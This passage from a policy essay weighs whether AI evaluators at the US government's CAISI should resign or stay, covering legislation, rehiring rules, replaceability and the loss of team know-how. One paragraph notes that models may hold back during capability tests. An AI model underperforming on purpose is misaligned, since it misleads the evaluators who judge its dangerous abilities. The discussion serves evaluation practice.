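But such a group has no one in charge who could order a colleague to keep a worse-paid job or stop the best engineers from all choosing the same company. Federal employees may discuss their career plans with one another, but the Hatch Act bars them from partisan activity on duty, so they could not use work time to organise a return for one party's candidate. Dividing the work probably means telling colleagues before resigning, staggering departures and keeping at least one person in each team who has run an evaluation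 from start to finish. The rest depends on legal and administrative tools, most of which already exist.

### Writing CAISI into law

No law requires CAISI to exist, so a commerce secretary could close the office that people are supposed to come back to. Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would protect CAISI by writing it into law. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) had proposed a much broader draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, two weeks earlier. FedScoop reported that the draft would fund CAISI, and Transformer reported that it would move the centre out of NIST.

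| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029 |
| Place in government | Inside NIST | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| Main role | Voluntary testing, with no regulatory power | Testing, plus licensing and overseeing private auditors |
| State AI laws | No pre-emption | Three-year ban on state rules for developing models |
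| Progress by December 2026 | Approved in committee | Never introduced as a whole |

The smaller bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI's director a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy and let the director send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. CAISI had neither guarantee during the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

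The bill would also help with recruitment. The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000, well above the usual federal cap. Fifteen people would equal about half of CAISI's current staff. The secretary would also have to report staffing gaps to Congress each year, along with any recommendations for filling them through fellowships or temporary assignments, so an administration that let the office empty would have to report that every year.

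The $20 million figure reflects House procedure more than opposition to the centre. Transformer traces it to a House rule that caps what new bills can authorise, currently at $20 million in this case. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and then withdrew it. He did the same with an amendment to remove the limit of 15 experts. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, thought CAISI should perhaps get even more than the amendments proposed.

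The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. In September 2024, the committee had approved a bill to establish a similar centre, according to Tech Policy Press. That bill was one of nine AI bills that Axios (2024) reported on that month, and it never became law. Five months after that vote, the AI Safety Institute faced the layoff plan without a statute authorising it.

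### The bills after the November elections

AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a legislative tracker, lists no step after the committee's vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill in the last weeks of this Congress, its supporters will have to start again. Only parts of the Great American AI Act have survived. One part of the draft, for example, became a bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

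Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely and estimated that Democrats could end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Those totals would fall short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto if every member votes. Trump's veto therefore still matters a great deal, as Revell (2026) also stressed in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*.

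A bill that only wrote CAISI into law would have a better chance of passing than most. A Republican sponsored such a bill in 2026, nobody on the committee opposed it, and Trump has requested more money in his own budget than it would authorise.

The danger is that the new majority in Congress puts CAISI's protection in a large package of binding rules, because a veto would then stop both. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued on 1 December that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver AI guardrails. In an August letter published by Sen. Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators had already told the administration that a rigorous process for evaluating frontier models "requires a statutory framework".

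### Ways back into a government job

Even a protected office would have to get its people back. Georgetown lent Ben Buchanan to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, and extend the assignment for up to two more. The two employers negotiate who pays the salary, and the agency does not have to hold a competition for the job. A new director could use the act to bring in university researchers, and perhaps METR's evaluators if METR qualified, without waiting for ordinary hiring.

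AI companies cannot lend staff under the act. Their employees could move to a university or non-profit, but would have to work there for 90 days before an agency could borrow them. Someone who waited for the result of the 7 November 2028 election before moving would still be ineligible on inauguration day.

The act also allows a career official to work outside the federal government temporarily without giving up federal employment. An evaluator could spend two years at a university or in New York's RAISE Act office. An assignment that began in January 2027 would end in January 2029, just as the next president took office. The official would then have to work for the government for as long as the assignment had lasted. But CAISI's managers would have to approve the assignment and could end it early, and having only around thirty staff would give them a defensible reason to refuse.

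Direct-hire authority speeds up the recruitment of permanent staff. Agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants and give preference to veterans. If the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, it can let other agencies skip those steps and appoint any qualified applicant after advertising the job. This could save a lot of time in hiring a biologist who can test AI models, but it would not raise the salary or provide a security clearance.

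An agency can reinstate former staff who held permanent jobs in the competitive civil service without making them compete against the public again. People who completed three years of service normally keep this eligibility for life, as do veterans with hiring preference. For others, it normally lasts three years from the day they left.

This makes the date of a resignation surprisingly important at an office as young as CAISI. Take an engineer who joined the government in March 2024:

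- Someone who resigned in February 2025 would lose eligibility in February 2028, eleven months before the inauguration.
- A resignation in December 2026 would preserve it until December 2029.
- By waiting until April 2027, the engineer would keep it for life.

However, reinstatement only allows an agency to rehire a former employee, and the agency can decline. People on temporary or fixed-term appointments do not earn eligibility, so anyone thinking of resigning should first check what kind of appointment they hold.

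The next president could also keep people who arrive under this one. Trump's Tech Force places young technologists in agencies for two years. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for them to stay. A fellow who joined CAISI in early 2027 would finish just as a new administration began hiring.

### Rosters and handover records

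These rules save time only if the new director knows whom to call, and time may be short. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days for each of three sets of rules, including the requirements for private auditors, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). An official who spent the first four months recruiting would have about two months left to write them.

A roster for AI testing might need only a few dozen names, compared with more than 10,000 in Project 2025's candidate database. It would need to record which tests each person had run and how recently, when their reinstatement eligibility expired, whether they had held a clearance, and which companies' models they couldn't test because of past jobs or shares. Most of this goes out of date, so somebody would have to call everyone on the list a few times a year. That person should probably work outside government.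 Current officials might still prefer to stay off the list, since a suspicious administration could treat being on it as evidence of disloyalty.

The people who stay will write the official handover. Under the Presidential Transition Act, agencies must have briefing materials ready by 1 November of an election year, before the vote. If CAISI has no evaluators left by then, a manager who has never run an evaluation may have to explain the work to the new president's team.

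A good record would include details that published reports usually leave out, such as the software set-ups that failed, the reasons the team distrusted a result, and the person to contact at each company. Staff who resign must leave official records behind, but they can put them in order first. After leaving government, they could write down general lessons about testing, as long as they left out classified material and companies' secrets.

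### How digital service staff are preparing

Former federal technologists have already started something similar. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F and remade the US Digital Service, whose engineers had helped to fix government websites. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists announced a series of meetings to learn from both units and design what might replace them. In *Introducing Digital Service Retros*, Vinton, Overmann and Barofsky (2026) invited both current staff and alumni, along with the lawyers, procurement specialists and congressional staff who had worked with the technologists.

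The organisers planned online workshops on three dates in February and meetings in Washington in early March, with an anonymous survey for people who preferred not to attend. They asked what had slowed the work, what was missing and what the government had "overbuilt". They could also draw on interviews with nearly 50 former digital service staff by the Federal Civic Tech Exit Project, run by two university centres. A summer programme would then develop the best ideas, and the organisers intended to share their findings with current officials and with future candidates and appointees.

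Much of this would suit CAISI. People who left and people who stayed could discuss why things had gone wrong while both still remembered. Including procurement specialists is especially sensible, because a new testing team will need to buy computing time before it can do much else. The main difference is that CAISI's evaluators cannot discuss their tests as openly as digital service staff can discuss a benefits website.

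The federation's project shows that it is possible to invite both people who resigned and people who stayed to plan together. Until 2029, there may be no real chance to find out whether a government will use the result.

### An office in name only

A statute can keep an office open after its budget, leaders and staff have gone, as happened in part to Australia's Climate Change Authority. Much of what weakened CAISI in 2026 would still have been legal under the AI Security and Innovation Act. The commerce secretary would choose the director, and the bill includes no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so the White House could have removed Collin Burns just as quickly. The director "may" publish evaluations but does not have to, so an administration could keep them unpublished by choosing a director who agreed to withhold them.

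Authorising $20 million doesn't provide the money either, because Congress appropriates it separately. For fiscal 2026, the statement accompanying the spending bill set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for CAISI, as Federal Budget IQ reported. CAISI's figure is only a maximum, so a hostile secretary could spend much less. The House's plan for 2027 would also give NIST about $160 million less than in 2026, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Changing "up to" to "no less than" might protect CAISI's staff more than many of the bill's longer clauses. The new Congress could do that in a spending bill, which Trump would find harder to veto than an AI bill.

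The bill could even hinder a friendly president. It would forbid federal and state governments to regulate a company's related activities using what the company gave CAISI. That might encourage companies to cooperate now, but a president who wanted binding rules in 2029 would have to collect much of the evidence again or ask Congress to change the law. The whole section would also expire after five years, so if Trump signed it in spring 2027, CAISI would lose its statutory protection in spring 2032, before the January 2033 inauguration.

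Plans written outside government have a different weakness, because the office may have changed by the time anyone uses them. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. The National Security Agency already has a leading role in cyber testing, and the White House has been drawing CAISI's senior officials closer. A detailed plan for an expanded office inside NIST might be useless by 2029, but test methods, realistic salaries and a current list of people willing to serve would be useful wherever the next president put the work.

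Dividing the work also assumes that CAISI, which was not hiring in late September 2026, can replace the people who leave.

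## What happens to the post when a safety-minded official resigns

How much CAISI loses when an evaluator resigns depends on who takes the post next, if anyone does. Similarly, an outside employer such as METR gains little from hiring the evaluator if it would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good. An official who expects to be replaced in government therefore has to consider whether someone else would do the outside job too.

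### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is how much of a person's work would happen anyway if that person left. The standard illustration comes from *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. He imagined a graduate called Sophie who saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who might have saved nine. Sophie therefore saves only one more life a week than would have been saved without her.

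The replaceability argument, if applied carelessly to CAISI, makes resigning look almost harmless, and 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the argument, later backed away from it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) pointed out that the argument shows only that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. An employer may find nobody suitable and leave the job empty, the best candidate may be far better than the next one, and the person who misses out can do something useful elsewhere. 80,000 Hours apologised for sometimes having given a misleadingly simple version of the argument, which it feared had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs.

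It also objected to people using the argument to excuse harmful work. By that reasoning, a CAISI official who thought an instruction was wrong could not justify carrying it out just because a successor would do so.

In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd defined a "replaceability factor" as the difference a person really makes divided by what they appear to achieve. A doctor who appears to save 100 lives but saves only ten who would otherwise have died has a factor of 10%. Todd guessed that competition for jobs cuts people's impact by about half on average, but thought the details of each case mattered more than any average. British barristers were Todd's example of near-total replaceability, because the number of places is fixed and many more people want them. CAISI's budget also limits its posts, but its staff are probably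 much harder to replace than barristers because good evaluators are hard to recruit.

### The comparison as a formula

When an evaluator resigns, the post can go to someone who cares about AI safety as much as the evaluator did, to someone indifferent, or to someone hostile to the work, or it can stay empty. Let W be the value of the evaluator's own work in the post. Let A, B, C and D be the value of the work done in each of those four cases, in that order, and let a, b, c and d be their probabilities, which add up to 1.

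Gain from staying = W − (a × A + b × B + c × C + d × D)

If O is what the official would achieve in the outside job, and R is what whoever would otherwise hold it would achieve, then:

Gain from leaving = O − R

The official should stay if the gain from staying is larger. Each value measures how much the work would help a government that wanted to restore AI testing in January 2029. D is normally about zero, although CAISI could spend the unused salary on computing time. C can be negative, because a hostile successor might drive colleagues out or damage the office's relations with AI companies.

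All the figures in the following example are invented. The official's own work in the post is worth 100.

| What happens to the post | Value of the work | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded successor | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| Indifferent successor | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Hostile successor | −50 | 10% | −5 |
| No successor | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Expected value if the official leaves | | 100% | 25 |

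The gain from staying is 100 − 25 = 75. Suppose the official would achieve 120 at METR, and METR's next choice would achieve 70. The gain from leaving is then 120 − 70 = 50, so the official should stay, even though they would achieve more at METR than in government.

Only the probability of a like-minded successor can reverse this answer. If it rose from 20% to 60%, and the other three probabilities shrank in proportion, the gain from staying would fall to 42.5 and the official should go. The break-even point is about 51%. While the probability stays at 20%, the split of the other 80% doesn't change the decision. Even if the successor were indifferent in all those cases, the gain from staying would still be 58. An official with these figures would need to know how likely the Commerce Department was to hire someone like-minded, but not whether it would otherwise leave the post empty or hire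 someone indifferent.

METR's alternatives matter too. If its next choice would achieve only 40, leaving would win by 80 to 75.

The formula ignores the job that each replacement leaves behind, which someone else may fill. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, criticised this kind of "Simple Analysis" for that omission. If the candidate METR turned down took the vacant post at CAISI, both organisations would have a capable evaluator, and little might be lost beyond the time each newcomer needed to settle in. If a like-minded successor came from another federal office, that office would have the vacancy instead.

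### Whether the government would fill the post

For much of 2025, an ordinary federal vacancy was likely to stay empty. Trump froze hiring on 20 January, and on 11 February he ordered agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety. The Office of Personnel Management's *Everyone has a plan until you step into the ring* reported roughly 68,000 hires and 317,000 departures in 2025, or about 4.7 departures for every hire, which exceeded the target.

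Executive Order 14356, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, 2025), introduced a more flexible system on 15 October 2025. Each agency must draw up an annual staffing plan and set up a committee to approve every vacancy it fills. Government Executive (2025) called this in effect an indefinite extension of the hiring freeze. But Vought and Kupor (2025), in *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, kept the one-for-four rule only until an agency had submitted its plan, due by 1 December. They also wanted political appointees to hold a majority on each committee and told committees not to defer routinely to others' recommendations.

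CAISI has two possible ways around the committee. The order exempts positions related to national security, which could cover much of the centre's work, though agencies must consult OPM about the exemption's scope. The order also allows any hire that a department head specifically approves, so Lutnick could authorise a replacement for a departing evaluator. CAISI did advertise for a research scientist that December.

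The rules therefore let political appointees largely decide what happens to the post. Appointees who want AI testing can replace an evaluator who resigns, while those who distrust the testers can keep the post vacant without announcing a cut, or approve a successor who suits them better.

Hiring picked up in 2026. NOTUS's *DOGE is officially ending agencies are hiring* (2026) reported that Trump had largely lifted the hiring freeze and that the government advertised more than 104,000 jobs in the first five months of the year, up from about 68,900 in the last five months of 2025. In July, Kupor's *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans* (2026) told agencies to reserve posts and money for technology staff, including AI specialists.

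The same guidance set a government-wide target for at least 33% of outside hires to be early-career recruits. An experienced evaluator's successor might therefore be a recent graduate, or someone from the Tech Force, which had aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). Even these recruits may be hard to find. Newhouse (2026) reported in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that Kupor was in Texas in November 2026, urging students to consider federal careers while young people's interest was waning.

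No public figure shows how many vacated technical posts agencies have refilled, and the closest one covers all kinds of federal work. Under the deferred resignation programmes of 2025, employees agreed to leave in return for a period of paid leave. An analysis reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) found that agencies had replaced 20,600 of them. OPM disputed the findings, but added that the analysis also showed about 85% had not been replaced. Together, these figures imply that agencies refilled about 15% of roughly 137,000 posts. The rate for resignations from CAISI is probably higher, because the programmes were meant to shrink the workforce.

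Averages also hide large differences between occupations. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) analysed OPM's data for January to August 2026 and found that departures were at about their usual rate and hiring was about a quarter below normal. But the government had hired only one food inspector, compared with nearly 300 by that point in a usual year, and the Treasury had made about 200 permanent hires instead of more than 6,000. A government-wide average could therefore be badly wrong for biologists who test AI models.

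On this evidence, the chance that a departing official would not be replaced was high in 2025 and has probably fallen since. CAISI's hiring pause and lack of a permanent director are less encouraging. The federal figures don't show how likely a successor is to be like-minded, the factor that decided the invented example.

### Who leaves after an election

Research on earlier changes of president suggests that most career officials stay. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the personnel records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011 to estimate how the chance of leaving changed with the political situation. It controls for age, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

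Among the government's roughly 7,000 senior career executives, the annual departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra people. Among staff in grades 13 to 15, just below them, the rate averaged 4.4% and fell by 0.4 percentage points in that first year, perhaps because some hoped for the jobs their superiors had vacated. CAISI advertised a research scientist's salary close to what Tech Force recruits earn in grades 13 and 14, so staff in grades 13 to 15 are probably the better comparison for its evaluators. At 4.4% a year, an office of thirty would lose one or two people annually.

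Bolton and colleagues also examined "mismatched" agencies, those that experts rated liberal under a Republican president or conservative under a Democrat. Mismatch had the most effect in an administration's first three years. In the third year, which for the current administration begins in January 2027, senior executives in mismatched agencies were 22% more likely to leave than those elsewhere. Among employees in the grades below them, the increase was only about half a percentage point.

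After the third year the effect faded, and in second terms senior executives in mismatched agencies became less likely to leave than others. One explanation the study offers is that people better able to work with the administration had by then replaced those who left. If so, the vacated posts went to people with different views, which would strengthen the case for staying. But the study also suggests that appointees may have come to trust the career staff who remained, which would fit the same numbers.

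These were ordinary transitions, with far fewer departures than the 317,000 of 2025, and the data leave out classified and sensitive jobs. Even the small effects are uncertain. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found partisan cycles in turnover among political appointees but none in the civil service. The two studies may be compatible, since a change among 7,000 executives could easily be too small to show up in figures for the whole civil service.

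*Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) presents a theoretical model in which officials who care about policy lose motivation when a president imposes decisions they dislike, and some quit to avoid being implicated. Moderates are the most likely to leave, while some officials with more extreme views prefer to wait for the next president. If CAISI followed this pattern, it would keep some of its most committed safety advocates but lose moderates whom a later government of either party might have found easier to employ.

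### What happens to the work

An official's work may lose its value even if they stay. The political scientist Mark Richardson surveyed federal executives about political interference in their agencies. Those who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do the things that build policy expertise. The survey can't prove that politicisation caused either, since executives who had already lost interest might also view their leaders more negatively. But the explanation is plausible. Moynihan argues in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that employees have little reason to improve their skills when leaders can easily remove them and do not value expertise.

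This could change the answer in the invented example. Suppose the halt on publication and the lack of influence reduced the value of the official's work from 100 to 60. The gain from staying would fall to 35 if the post's other outcomes kept their values, or to 45 if every value for the post shrank by the same 40%. Both are below the 50 from leaving, so the official should go.

Filling a post doesn't always preserve the work either, as changes of mayor in Brazil have shown. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared municipalities where a new party had narrowly won with those where the ruling party had narrowly held on. Chance largely decides such close elections, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the change of party.

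New mayors' parties brought in new managers and ordinary staff across several public services. The earlier *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco) found that after a change of party, the share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher and the workforce grew. Yet test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. Local schools that the municipality did not run showed no such effect, so a general decline in the area is an unlikely explanation. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results.

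The fall in scores was small, and replacing many school staff at once is much more disruptive than losing one AI evaluator. But scores fell even though the workforce was larger, so a count of refilled posts would not have shown the damage. Even a capable, like-minded successor at CAISI would probably achieve less than their predecessor until they had learned the job.

### What data would settle the matter

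To estimate the probabilities for AI posts, researchers would need a record of every technical employee who has left CAISI since January 2025. For each departure, it would show when the person left, where they went, whether and when CAISI filled the post, and what experience the successor had. Researchers would also need the shortlists for both the CAISI posts and the outside jobs, to see how much stronger each chosen candidate was than the runner-up.

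Outside experts could indirectly judge a successor's attitude to safety, which personnel files do not record, by comparing evaluations from before and after the change. They would assess how thoroughly each evaluation tested for dangerous capabilities, without being told who had done it. While CAISI's reports stay unpublished, only people inside the government could arrange such a review.

CAISI has probably had too few departures to give reliable percentages. Adding other federal offices that employ AI and security specialists would give more cases, but those offices may differ in pay, leadership and hiring rules. If Congress passed the AI Security and Innovation Act, the annual reports on staffing gaps it would require could help.

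OPM publishes monthly workforce data, but even its figures by occupation and agency may be too broad to track a small office within NIST. Heckman (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*, that OPM had also disabled public access to two dashboards as a precaution while it reviewed the underlying data.

An official who has to decide before better data exist can still ask how the current post and the new job would be filled without them. In its 2015 article, 80,000 Hours suggested asking a potential employer what it would do if it could not hire you. A CAISI evaluator could ask METR that question, and ask a trusted manager whether the Commerce Department would approve a replacement and who might apply.

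## Whether a team's know-how survives its dissolution

Even a good replacement has to learn the job, and the people best able to teach it may have left. If every evaluator at CAISI resigned, their test questions, software and reports would stay on government computers, where a new team could open them. Whether the new team could do the same work would depend on how much of its skill the old team had written down.

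### Skill in people and in shared habits

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and from one another, and that documents do not fully record. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can put into words. Adults teach it by showing a child what to do and letting the child make mistakes. Although written knowledge is very hard to lose once enough people have copies, tacit knowledge can die out if people stop practising it and nobody learns it from them.

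Some of a team's know-how belongs to the group more than to any one member. Suppose a model does unexpectedly badly on a set of biology questions. An engineer suspects the software, because a time limit caused a similar drop last year. A biologist notices that most of the wrong answers involve one laboratory technique, and a third colleague knows whom to ring at the company to find out whether the model has changed. If they all resign and take different jobs, each keeps their own part of the skill, but the engineer no longer works with a biologist, and the biologist's new colleagues may not use test software. If only one of them returned in 2029, the new team might not realise which skills it lacked.

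In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard makes a similar point about aircraft factories, where a firm can lose experience through layoffs even if no worker forgets anything. The government probably lost some knowledge of this kind when 18F was closed, which interrupted its projects, and when staff left CISA.

### Reinventing the bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) challenges the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. It argues that if design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people with the necessary skill would be gone, and engineers with only the drawings and instructions would have to reinvent much of the work.

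The two sociologists draw part of their evidence from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Its founders expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning it into a bomb to be fairly simple. The sociologists recounted in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

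MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories about how they worked. Designers relied heavily on judgement, and test explosions showed them and their colleagues whether that judgement was good. Many were nervous about a future without tests, when they would have to depend much more on computer simulations.

The last evidence comes from the spread of the bomb to other countries. The Soviet and British programmes both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but both ended up reinventing more than they copied. The British case is especially relevant to officials who plan to return to government. William Penney, who led the work on the British bomb, had been at Los Alamos, but Britain still took more than five years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. Some of that time went on producing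 plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of it.

MacKenzie calls the study's evidence strong but not conclusive, and concedes that later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is and can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power. Both concessions apply more strongly to AI testing. METR, the British institute and the AI companies all employ people who test frontier models, so if CAISI's team broke up, the government would lose its own expertise but the skill would survive elsewhere.

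### The missing recipe for Fogbank

The United States has had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. It made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped, and later dismantled the production plant. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, planned to refurbish the W76 and needed more of the material. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

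NNSA recognised the danger early and had a sensible plan. It would build a new plant in time for two years of practice, experiment meanwhile in a small surviving pilot plant, and consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which halved the practice time. After 2003 the agency moved the pilot plant's money elsewhere, which stopped work there for a while. NNSA also dropped the substitute at first, partly because it was confident it could make a material it had made before. Yet in its own review of an earlier warhead project, it had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

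In March 2007 the agency found problems in the finished Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop the substitute;
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby for a year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

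The largest item went partly on paying a skilled team to stay ready while it had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

People still disagree about what the episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's answers to common questions. In them, NNSA denied losing the recipe but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the restart. The Center itself read GAO's findings as evidence of terrible management, not of missing expertise. GAO did blame management for the delay, and noted that the delay in opening the new plant was almost exactly as long as the programme's.

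NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* recommends a Los Alamos laboratory article on the technical explanation with the words "It's the impurity, stupid!" One of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material turned out to need, and modern processing removed it. The original workers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down or told their successors. They might have noticed sooner that something was wrong, but that is a guess.

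Lost experience caused the problem, which poor management then made expensive. A future CAISI director could avoid some of the expense by starting early and by not assuming that an office can still test models because it once did.

### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss in factories, where workers usually need fewer hours per unit as they gain experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. Their estimates implied that each month a yard lost about a quarter of the knowledge it had gained from production, so a yard that stopped building would have about 3% left after a year. They did not find that worker turnover explained the loss.

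Later work on the same shipyards weakens that result. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and found much slower forgetting. The shipbuilders may also have learned less than their rising output suggests. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had shown that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, equipment per worker also rose and the ships became more likely to develop dangerous fractures.

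Benkard had better data, from Lockheed's records of the direct labour hours spent on each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell at first, as the theory of learning predicts, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as many as the first. But orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, and when production picked up again, workers needed more time per plane than their predecessors had.

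Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and none fitted as well as forgetting. The model uses the same formula as Argote and colleagues:

Experience this month = δ × experience last month + aircraft built last month

Here δ is the share of experience that survives each month. Benkard's best estimate is 0.96, so 61% (0.96¹²) survives a year. If production stops, nothing replaces the experience that is lost, and after four years the firm has 14% (0.96⁴⁸) of its original experience.

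The formula also shows what happens if a firm keeps working at half its former pace. The last column applies to a firm that had been producing steadily long enough to gain experience as fast as it lost it.

| Time since the change | Experience left after a complete stop | Experience left at half the former pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 81% |
| 2 years | 38% | 69% |
| 3 years | 23% | 62% |
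| 4 years | 14% | 57% |

By Benkard's estimates, the firm would need about 3.4 times as many hours to build a plane with 14% of its experience left as with all of it, but only about 1.4 times as many with 57% left. If AI testing worked the same way, even a badly reduced CAISI would be far more useful to the next president than a closed one.

Lockheed never stopped production during the period Benkard studied, so using the formula to estimate how much know-how survives a complete stop goes beyond the data. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in δ, the share of know-how retained each month. In a simpler version of the model, δ was 0.952, which would leave 9% after four years instead of 14%.

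Lockheed's circumstances were unusual too. Under its union contract, senior workers could move into the jobs of junior ones when the company cut staff, and a single opening could shift as many as ten people into work they had to relearn. CAISI's engineers don't rotate between jobs like that. Laid-off assembly workers also had few chances to keep building airliners elsewhere, while an evaluator who leaves for METR can test frontier models the next month. The 14% is best read as an illustration of how quickly a modest monthly loss adds up.

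### What an AI testing team would lose

Skill at drawing out everything a model can do is the closest equivalent in AI evaluation to a weapons designer's judgement. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot do the task, but it may also mean that the model refused, that it held back, or that the software cut it off too early. Experienced evaluators develop a sense of which possibility to test next and when further effort is unlikely to raise the score. Knowing when to stop is probably more important, because a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability is only as reliable as the attempt to bring it out. A successor will learn little of this from the team's code unless someone has also left a record of the failed attempts.

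Interpreting odd results takes similar judgement. An unexpectedly high score can come from a real advance or from test questions that leaked into the model's training data, and someone who has seen both may tell them apart faster than a newcomer with a checklist. Evaluators improve this judgement when people use a released model and discover what the tests missed, much as weapons designers learned from test explosions. After a team breaks up, its members no longer learn from those discoveries together.

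Evaluators also learn which company engineers give straight answers and which assurances they need to check. Company staff learn whether the government's testers understand the model and keep its details confidential. By 2029, many of the company employees who now know CAISI's evaluators may have changed jobs, so even a team that came back complete would have to rebuild some of these relationships.

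Other parts of the work would survive a break much better. A biologist will still know in 2029 which steps of a laboratory procedure usually go wrong, and a good experimental design remains useful after the model it was written for is obsolete.

### Whether old skill would be worth keeping

The strongest objection is that AI methods change so quickly that a team from 2026 would have little worth preserving. Benkard's data partly support this. In the late 1970s Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar, which the same workers built in the same plants. Only about 70% of their experience on one version counted towards the other, and the first of the new planes needed about 25% more labour as a result. Benkard treats 70% as an upper limit for what would carry over to a completely different aircraft. Frontier models could easily change more between 2026 and 2029 than the TriStar did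 between versions.

Any plan to disband the team and call it back later has a serious problem, because the members would be out of practice as a group and some of what they remembered would no longer apply.

The objection that testing methods go out of date is much weaker against keeping a working team, because people who test each new generation of models replace their old methods as they go. It is harder to say whether that team would be better than a new one recruited in January 2029 from METR, the British institute and the AI companies. The recruits would know the latest models at least as well, and might know them better if CAISI had lost access or good staff in the meantime. They would still have to learn to work with one another, find out what the unpublished results meant and get to know specialists in other agencies.

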